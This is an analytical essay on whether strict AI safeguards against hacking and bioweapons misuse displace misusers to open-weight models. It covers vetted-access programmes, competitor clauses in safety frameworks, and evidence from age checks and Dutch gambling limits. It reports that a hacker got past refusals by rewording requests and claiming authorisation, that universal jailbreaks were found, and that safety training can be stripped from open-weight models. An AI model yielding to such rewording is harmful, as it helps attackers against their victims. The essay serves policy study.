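For ordinary hacking, the gap between open-weight and closed models may hardly matter. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a careless man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the man could now automate the same attacks with Qwen 3.6, which runs on local hardware, and concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should put less effort into strong guardrails and more into securing the systems that attackers target.

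The case fits that conclusion awkwardly, because the hacker had not left the closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he was authorised to test the target. The closed models were therefore hardly stricter than an open-weight one would have been, and exit can hardly weaken a policy that prevents so little. Uren accepts that this does not prove safeguards ineffective, and concludes only that a provider cannot tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing more about the user.

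The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two newer closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat refusals across many kinds of request. A provider that learns of a jailbreak can patch the model for everyone, which lowers qs again.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the developer has more lasting influence over what the model is able to do. Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing it. According to Maier (2026), in *Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security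 tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

The company then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

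| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal worked, but its effect was small compared with what the rest of the training added. K3.1 Pro gained nearly 48 points over K3, and would have gained 57 without the removal. In the worked example, lowering qo by the same proportion, from 20% to about 18%, would cut the displacement rate from 24% to 21%. AISI later found that the released model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on new cyber ranges, which also suggests that plenty of ability remained.

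Misusers can leave Moonshot's models too. One who finds K3.1 Pro lacking can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. The removal therefore lowered the best open-weight score on that test from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half as much as it lowered the score of Moonshot's own model. If DeepSeek had made the same removal, the effect on misusers would have been larger.

Other developers have gone in the opposite direction. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Z.ai did, however, give access only to selected security partners at first. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes that before a release, developers ask whether the model is safe and whether the world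 around it is ready, and that they release in stages while defences improve. It also calls for research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence, something Moonshot attempted on a modest scale. A closed provider can't control which of these approaches the next open-weight developer will take, so it can't treat qo as stable.

### What the formula leaves out

The displacement rate counts successful attempts by misusers. It omits several other effects of exit. Some of these make strict policies look worse, and one makes them look better.

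One drawback of strictness is that a closed provider can no longer monitor misusers who have left. If monitoring would have led the provider to 10% of the misusers in the worked example, it loses 40 detections when 400 of them leave. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places where nobody can audit it. Gomes is writing mainly about restrictions on open-weight models and chips, but the argument also applies to strict closed models. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that their employees were using banned public AI tools. Those employees had probably moved to chatbots like ChatGPT, so the survey shows that bans can push use out of sight, but not that users move to open-weight models.

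The value of monitoring also depends on whether the provider acts on what it finds. The closed models flagged the hacker in Addis Ababa ten times, and he carried on, so little would have been lost if he had switched to an open-weight model.

The formula also leaves out lost revenue. If 2% of a provider's customers are defenders who each pay three times the average, and all of them leave, the provider loses 6% of its revenue even if no misuser has moved. It loses less if the defenders move only their blocked work. A profitable company can absorb a 6% loss, but one that depends on security firms may have to loosen the safeguard.

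Strict policies can also cause harm by weakening defenders. In the first example, the defender gets 60 from the open-weight model instead of 100 from an unrestricted closed one, and that 40-point loss may leave a flaw unpatched or slow the response to an attack. If the policy prevents 190 successful attacks but leaves defenders unable to stop 50 others, it prevents 140 on net. If it leaves them unable to stop more than 190, it does more harm than good.

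Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, believes the balance favours defenders (*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, 2026). Saxe reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models that dedicated teams monitor, and notes that they already have open-weight models a few months behind the closed ones. Saxe would therefore make frontier cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

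In the formula's terms, Saxe thinks that e is high and that qo may even exceed ql, because attackers can strip an open-weight model of its safety training and train it further for hacking. If that is right, exit could cancel the whole benefit of a strict policy. The best direct test of this claim is more than a year old. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training a version of gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before the model's release in August 2025. That version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. This is evidence against Saxe's claim as of 2025, but the claim could still hold in 2026 because a stronger open-weight model might do better.

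Saxe also points out that AI tools for tricking people have been available for years without transforming how attackers work, which supports the view that attackers adopt AI slowly. If they do, fewer of them will make the effort to set up an open-weight model, and a strict closed policy will keep more of its effect. Saxe can use slow adoption to argue that frontier models are less dangerous than people fear, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that attackers have already gone elsewhere.

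Delay is the one factor missing from the worked example that favours strict policies. A safeguard that works only until open-weight models catch up still prevents harm in the meantime. If the example's 1,000 attempts recur every month, the policy at first prevents 190 successes a month. If the open-weight model matches the lenient closed model after half a year, and the share of misusers who leave stays at 40%, the policy then prevents 150 a month. The figure drops to zero only if all of them leave. By the end of that half year, the provider will probably have released a better model with abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

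AISI describes the gap of several months as time for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, but how much they gain depends on how fast they can patch. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses "Black October", a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures that autumn. Lambert took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet. The strain also suggests that a few more months would help defenders, because flaws were turning up faster than people could comfortably fix them.

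### The marginal-risk argument

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Absolute risk is all the harm someone could do with the model, whether or not they could have done the same with another. If a closed model helps a hacker who could get equally good help from GLM-5.2, its absolute risk is high but its marginal risk is low.

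The existence of an open-weight alternative is not enough to justify relaxing a closed provider's safeguards. Blocking misusers burdens legitimate users without reducing harm only if almost all of those misusers would do the same harm elsewhere, because the marginal risk of a lenient policy falls to zero only as the displacement rate approaches 100%. In the worked example, a good open-weight model is available and 40% of misusers use it, yet dropping the policy would add 190 successful attacks.

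The same reasoning can justify releasing open weights. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot's stated aim is not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company justifies the release by noting that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company adds that open access helps people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review.

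That comparison leaves out the closed models' safeguards. A closed model may be better at hacking, but an attacker can't use that ability if a classifier blocks most of their requests. The harm an open-weight release adds depends on what misusers can already do with strict closed models and existing open-weight models. They can do less with either than with a closed model whose safeguards are off. Moonshot's case would be stronger if it relied on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download.

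### Safety frameworks that depend on competitors

Several companies have written this kind of reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply to dangerous capabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider risk relative to their competitors' models. Under this approach, a company might lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The three best-known frameworks take competitors into account in different ways.

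OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it will not appreciably raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the April 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

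Anthropic's policy originally made no allowance for what competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

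Anthropic's policy now has two tiers. The first contains plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, such as keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a careless competitor. If the wording of Anthropic's policy stays in place, a release like GLM-5.2 gives Anthropic no reason to remove its biology classifier, but it does make the stricter tier less likely to take effect.

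Google DeepMind's clause was broader than either. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and that sentence did not list conditions as OpenAI's did. The company has since revised the framework, most recently as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), so the 2025 wording is better evidence of how the company reasoned than of what it now requires of itself.

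### Are such clauses a good idea?

One argument for these clauses is that useless safeguards do harm. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic defend the approach because it lets them reduce safeguards where stricter ones would not meaningfully lower the total risk. If open-weight models already give everyone a certain kind of help with hacking, a closed provider that refuses it mostly drives away people like the defender in the example. A company under commercial pressure might also loosen its safeguards even without a clause. A published clause at least gives outsiders conditions to hold the company to, and OpenAI's would require it to admit the change.

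The case against them is partly practical. GovAI points out that a company relying on such a clause would have to assess the rival model's capabilities and verify that its safeguards are weaker, and may lack the information to do so. Open-weight models make this easier because any company can download and test them. But testing won't show how many misusers have moved, and without that number a company can't know whether loosening would add 190 successful attacks or none. The company also has an incentive to find that the risk is low, because loosening could win back customers.

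Critics also fear a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Small steps can add up even if each company acts in good faith. If five developers in turn each raise the total risk by 5% over the level the previous one left, the total rises by 28%, and a company that tracked only its own marginal risk would miss the combined increase.

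Closed and open-weight developers could also use each other's models to justify taking more risk. OpenAI could cite a new Chinese open-weight model as a reason to relax its safety policy, and the Chinese developer could then justify releasing a stronger model by saying it still trailed OpenAI's.

Regular reports on absolute risk would make such a drift easier to see. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the new policy, that Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are supposed to give the overall picture, including cases where a model poses a serious absolute risk but adds little to what rivals' models already make possible. Readers could compare one report with the next, but this would not oblige anyone to stop the drift.

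OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival gives the least protection when the rival's model has open weights. Nobody supervises a user who runs such a model alone, so almost any safeguard on a closed model would satisfy the promise. The promise would still stop OpenAI from copying a careless closed competitor, but against an open-weight model, almost the only constraint is the requirement that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

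A company could meet that requirement more convincingly by loosening its safeguards one task at a time. If several open-weight models can already explain a well-known type of attack, the company can test them on it, publish the results and stop blocking that explanation. The same evidence would not justify helping with a 30-step intrusion that open-weight models cannot finish, or with biological work that they do badly. The company would then base each change on the qo measured for that task, so a single impressive release from a competitor would not lower the whole standard.

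## Can vetted access keep legitimate users from leaving?

A provider can also loosen its safeguards for particular people instead of particular tasks. If the same safeguards apply to everyone, the legitimate users who most need a blocked task have the most reason to leave. A better classifier can't always let them through, because defenders and attackers often send the same request. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Vetted access relies on who is asking and what they do for a living, information the request doesn't contain.

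In the earlier example with invented scores, a hospital defender got 40 points from the strict closed model and 60 from an open-weight one, after subtracting the burden of switching. Suppose vetting raises the closed model's value to 90, with a few safeguards still in place, and the burden of applying subtracts 10. The defender then stays, because the closed model is worth 80. The defender would do better by switching only if the burden of applying exceeded 30 points. Misusers face the same filter as before unless they pass the checks. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the financial firm Robert W. Baird, told AsiaOne in July that American AI companies should move to this kind of "controlled capability allocation" instead of simply removing their guardrails.

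### One model under two names

Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos in its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model, and only users Anthropic has vetted can get Mythos.

Outside the restricted fields, Fable's customers lose very little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

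Vetted access gives approved security workers a model that is probably more capable than any they could download. AISI found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, and Anthropic has released two better versions since. On CVE Rediscovery, a test based on known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so some defenders may still leave over price.

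At first, in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing critical software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the organisations added in June included power, water and healthcare companies. Since October, individuals have been able to apply too.

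### How the security programmes work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
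| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do such work, for instance with a professional certification or a redacted test report, and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. The company forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

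OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak and offers tiers named Blue and Red. Individuals must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Blue reduces refusals on two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The more closely guarded GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI gives no target time for a decision, saying only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on a broader review.

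Neither company says on its programme pages how many people it has admitted or turned away. The closest figure to a public count is the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing by June.

### Biologists have fewer options

Approval for security work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. In August, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a separate program developed with the US government. That program is now the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved researchers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards.

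OpenAI has a life science programme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before deciding. Approved institutions get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, though OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons. A biologist at a small laboratory without a service agreement apparently can't apply, but could put a question to DeepSeek V4 Pro through OpenRouter in a few minutes.

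### Hugging Face got access after it had left

OpenAI's vetted-access programme was about five months old when the company's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into the programme. By then Hugging Face had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so membership came too late to prevent that exit, though it might win back later work.

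The admission is poor evidence of how fast an ordinary victim could get help, because OpenAI had caused the intrusion and had a strong reason to hurry. A hospital attacked by strangers would have to wait behind other applicants. The case does show that defenders need approval before an attack. Hugging Face's advice to keep a tested model ready could apply to a vetted closed model as well as to a downloaded one.

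Earlier approval might not have kept this job on a closed model. OpenAI warns that approved users can still get refusals, particularly when a request looks offensive or ambiguous, and a request containing a log full of real attack commands could easily look both.

### Delay

The work Hugging Face needed falls under Anthropic's Defense Access, with its two-day target. Approval is sometimes faster. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. The target has also improved. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic promised most applicants an answer within seven business days. But the whole intrusion lasted about four days, so two days would have been a long wait.

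Users can face further delays after approval. On Anthropic's enterprise plans, an administrator must then assign access to the right people. Customers who use Claude through an outside cloud company wait about five more business days for Mythos.

Approved users can also lose access at short notice. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told these users to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them. A security team that has to respond at any hour would be wise to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even after a closed provider has approved the team.

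### People whom the programmes leave out

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face objected in July that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models. Both programmes have widened since then, but some groups still have trouble getting access.

A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two testers with recognised certifications and can document recent work. A consultant who works alone can't meet the two-tester requirement, and individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover writing exploits. Even an approved firm may use the models only on its own systems until Anthropic separately approves each service it offers to clients, and client work is most of a testing firm's business. Anthropic aims to decide on each service in about a week.

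Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers a country's laws, the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that a government will force an approved organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos Preview, but a large public institution is much easier to check than a small company abroad. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations in other countries. The exclusions may be sensible, but they give excluded companies a strong reason to download an open-weight model.

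Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers offer special access for research on defence, but that researchers who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Foerster sees open models as another option. The interview appeared in September, before Anthropic introduced its current tiers. A university can now apply for Red Team Access, but Anthropic's list of what to submit covers company red teams, testing firms and government teams. A research group that writes exploits to publish papers about them doesn't fit any of these categories well.

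### Checks that drive people away

The engineer who blogs as techtipsy objected to showing an identity document at all, but some users who are willing to show one are still rejected. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI had rejected their application for private research even though they passed the identity check. The researcher said OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case. This is one user's account, but according to OpenAI's help page, support staff can't override a decision. Anthropic has acknowledged that it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. They can reapply after seven days.

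The checks continue after approval. Individual members of Daybreak lose access if their security key or account settings stop meeting the rules. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer let Defense Access users connect with long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, so some companies will have to rebuild their connections. These rules protect everyone else, because a stolen account with reduced safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, but they also make staying more burdensome for honest users.

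Anthropic also keeps members' data to check for misuse. Under an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, it rejected organisations whose contracts barred it from storing their data. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join and keep that exemption. Anthropic is developing a system that would keep the data in cloud storage the customer controls. That may satisfy a bank, but probably not an exploit developer like Paolo Stagno, who worries about details of sensitive flaws leaving his own machines.

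### False credentials

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but argues that, combined with OpenAI's other safeguards, they reduce the risk enough to let more defenders use stronger models. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much fraud such a programme could tolerate. In that example, 300 of 1,000 misuse attempts succeeded with a lenient closed model and 110 under the strict policy. If 5% of the misusers got vetted access and then did as well as with the lenient model, their 50 attempts would produce 15 successes instead of 5.5. The total would rise from 110 to about 120, so the policy would keep 95% of its benefit.

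The loss would be greater if the impostors were the most skilled attackers, which is plausible because skilled attackers can more easily pass for professionals. The number of successes is also a poor measure of the loss in biology, where a single one could be catastrophic. The most dangerous applicants may not need to lie about their jobs. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme could have real degrees and a real laboratory, so checking their identity would not reveal their purpose.

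One of Anthropic's answers is to give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos in the background, scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Security companies are building similar tools. Such tools could reach a small hospital that would never apply for vetted access, but a tool that only suggests patches would not help someone trying to understand an attack in progress.

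### What would show that vetting works?

A high retention rate among members of a vetted-access program would not show that the program keeps most of the legitimate users a filter blocks. Suppose a filter blocks the work of 1,000 security professionals. Of these, 300 apply for vetted access, the provider approves 240, and 200 still use its model for security work six months later. The provider would have kept 83% of its members but only 20% of the people whose work it blocked. It would still have to find out what the other 800 did.

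It would also need a comparison group, because people who apply probably already wanted to stay. Anthropic could use its backlog to compare applicants who got Red Team Access early with similar applicants who were still waiting, asking both groups how much of their security work they now do with open-weight models. If the waiting applicants had moved much more of their work to those models, approval would probably explain the difference. The comparison would miss some of the benefit of vetted access, since Anthropic gives Defense Access to applicants who qualify for it while they wait for the higher tier.

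Neither company's programme pages include retention figures. Anthropic says high demand has slowed its Red Team reviews, so many professional testers evidently think Claude is worth applying for. However, they may be using GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro while they wait.

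## What happens when a law binds some suppliers and the rest are a click away?

Researchers have measured displacement more directly in two other markets, pornography in the United States and online gambling in the Netherlands. In both, new rules restricted some websites while others remained easy to access.

### Age checks for pornography

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites whose content was more than one-third pornographic to check that visitors were adults, using government identification or a commercial service. Other states passed similar laws, usually with stricter checks. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from almost every other state with such a law. XVideos, a Czech competitor, ignored the laws, so its visitors noticed no change.

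*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect with Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state relative to its own peak. To estimate what people would have searched for without the laws, the study used a method called synthetic control. No single state is a good stand-in for Louisiana, so the method blends states without the law, weighted so that searches in the blend match Louisiana's before the law took effect. Any later difference between Louisiana and the blend is the estimated effect. A more flexible version of the method covered all the states together.

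The researchers first tried this on Louisiana. They then publicly registered their predictions and methods before studying the states that followed, which left them less room to pick a convenient result, though they later dropped several search terms and one of their planned checks.

Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, and searches for "VPN" rose by 23.6%. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a connection through another place, so a user in Texas can appear to be in California. The researchers ran 800 variations of the analysis for each term, using different dates and statistical methods. Searches moved in the predicted direction in at least 98% of the variations for each of the two sites and in 81% for VPNs. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the journal version, gives the same main figures.

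Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so it lost more searches than XVideos gained. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48, or about 31% of what Pornhub lost. The two sites had only about 40% of the market, so other sites may have picked up more of the lost searches.

Searches are an imperfect guide to visits. Many people reach a site through a bookmark, and search data don't show how long they stay or how old they are. Worldwide, searches for the two sites tracked their traffic closely, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but a new law can change that relationship by prompting people to search for a site they have never used. Google also locates users by their internet address, so someone in Texas who searches for Pornhub through a Californian VPN isn't counted in the Texan figures. And a person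 may search for a VPN once and then use it for years, or never install it.

Some people have drawn strong conclusions despite these limits. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, studied searches for "VPN" and "free porn" and called the effectiveness of the state laws questionable, partly because minors are good at using VPNs. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* objected that the study fell into "fairly well established traps". Search data alone cannot show how minors responded, because nobody knows which searches were theirs.

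### Hours instead of searches

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided most of these problems by measuring time. They used data from about 550,000 Americans who had let the research company Comscore record their browsing. The software recorded visits even when a person used a VPN. Brown and colleagues compared changes in states where Pornhub had just closed with changes in states where it had not, over about two months. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites, they found roughly this:

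| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never complied | 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that did not comply | 10 |
| Left these adult sites altogether | 10 |

Comscore's data don't show whether someone is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure by counting the time people still spent on restricted sites as VPN use.

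The users behind the first 50 hours never had to move, so those hours don't count as displacement. Of the 50 hours on restricted sites, about 10 went to another supplier. If the aim had been to end all 50, the displacement rate would be about 20%. With VPN hours included, users undid 80% of the intended reduction. A study that counted only switches between sites would have missed most of the evasion.

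Comscore's panel provides the best measurement of displacement in this market, but it contains only adults, and the laws were meant to keep out minors. Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence about minors. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without them.

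The panel also missed private browsing and consisted mainly of desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. These gaps make the exact hours hard to apply to the whole country, but they are less likely to have created the pattern, since the data from the comparison states had the same gaps.

Time spent on the sites that did not comply rose by about 21%, much less than the 48% rise in searches for XVideos. The figures cover different sites, but new visitors are also more likely than regulars to search for a site by name, so search data may exaggerate how many people move.

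European rules have a similar weakness. Britain legally requires age checks for pornography (*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, 2026). In a study of European age checks, *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites, using two commercial VPNs to appear to be in countries that don't require the checks. One site blocked both VPNs, and two others asked for proof of age wherever the visitor seemed to be. The other 151 let the researchers avoid the check by choosing another country. This test doesn't measure how many people evade the checks.

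### Deposit limits in the Netherlands

Gambling regulators use the term "channelisation" for the share of play that stays with licensed operators. They can measure it by counting players or money. The money measure is usually gross gaming revenue, which is stakes minus prizes, or the amount players lose.

On 1 October 2024 the Netherlands tightened its rules for licensed gambling sites. Once a player's net deposits at a site pass €700 in a month, or €300 for players under 24, the site should normally refuse further deposits unless the player can afford to lose more. *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), by the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, reports a large effect on licensed sites. The share of accounts losing over €1,000 a month fell from 3.9% to 0.9%, and the share of revenue from such accounts fell from 74% to 21%.

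The limit applies separately at each operator, so some players got round it without leaving the licensed market. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026) found that the number of accounts in use had risen to 1.38 million while the number of players had not risen, and suggested that some people were spreading their play to avoid the limits. Part of the fall in large losses per account may therefore reflect people splitting the same losses between casinos. Average losses per player at licensed sites also fell, from €160 a month in early 2024 to €124 in late 2025.

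The two measures of channelisation moved differently. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2025* (2025) provides the figures for 2024, and its *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Najaar 2025* (2025) provides the first estimates for 2025.

| Period | Players who used only licensed sites | Share of money, original method | Share of money, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
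| January to June 2024 | about 91% | 58% | |
| After the limits, late 2024 | 91% | 50% | |
| January to June 2025 | 94%, probably too high | 49% | 56% |
| July to December 2025 | 91% | | 53% |

The corrected data leave out three illegal operators whose search figures looked manipulated, so the 53% for late 2025 can't be compared with the 58% for early 2024.

In its annual report, the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) suggested that players may be moving to illegal sites to escape rules they find restrictive, and called this worrying because those sites protect them much less. But the regulator's estimates show illegal revenue growing from the second half of 2023, more than a year before the limits. At about the same time as the limits, the government also raised the gambling tax, from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, and phased out sponsorship by gambling companies. The Kansspelautoriteit's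 *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written with the finance ministry, concluded that the changes in channelisation could not be attributed to the tax.

The licensed share of money can also fall without all the lost licensed revenue moving to illegal sites. Licensed operators took €777 million in the first half of 2024, or about €388 million a quarter. If that was 58% of the market, illegal sites took about €281 million a quarter. In the last three months of the year, licensed sites took €306 million and illegal ones an estimated €305 million. Licensed revenue had fallen by about €82 million and illegal revenue had risen by about €24 million, so about 29% of the lost licensed revenue would have been displaced to illegal sites. By this reckoning, the licensed share fell mainly because the licensed market shrank.

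Another figure from the same regulator implies a much higher rate. Searches for the 100 most popular illegal sites rose by 23% after the limits. If revenue rose in line with searches, illegal sites gained about €60 million a quarter, almost 75% of what licensed sites lost. Both calculations use data from before the regulator removed the three suspect operators. Both also attribute every change to the limits, although a European football championship had raised licensed revenue in June 2024 and the illegal market was already growing.

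### The dispute over illegal play

Illegal casinos do not report their revenue, so the Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, estimates it from Google searches. Nederlandse Loterij, a partly state-owned company that runs a licensed betting site, noticed that many customers reached the site by searching for its name. *Zoekvolumemethode om omvang illegale markt te schatten* describes the formula the regulator based on this. For a licensed brand with S searches a month, the regulator estimates revenue as 78 × S^0.94. For an illegal brand it replaces 78 with 218, so it expects 2.8 times as much revenue from the same number of searches.

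The regulator based the 2.8 on incidental information about a few illegal operators and calls the estimate uncertain. Nederlandse Loterij had proposed a ratio of two or three. It drew on research by Ernst & Young, which had interviewed industry experts and concluded that players spend three to ten times as much per account at illegal sites. As a licensed operator, Nederlandse Loterij has an interest in how large the illegal market appears, though the regulator checked its method against data on individual companies.

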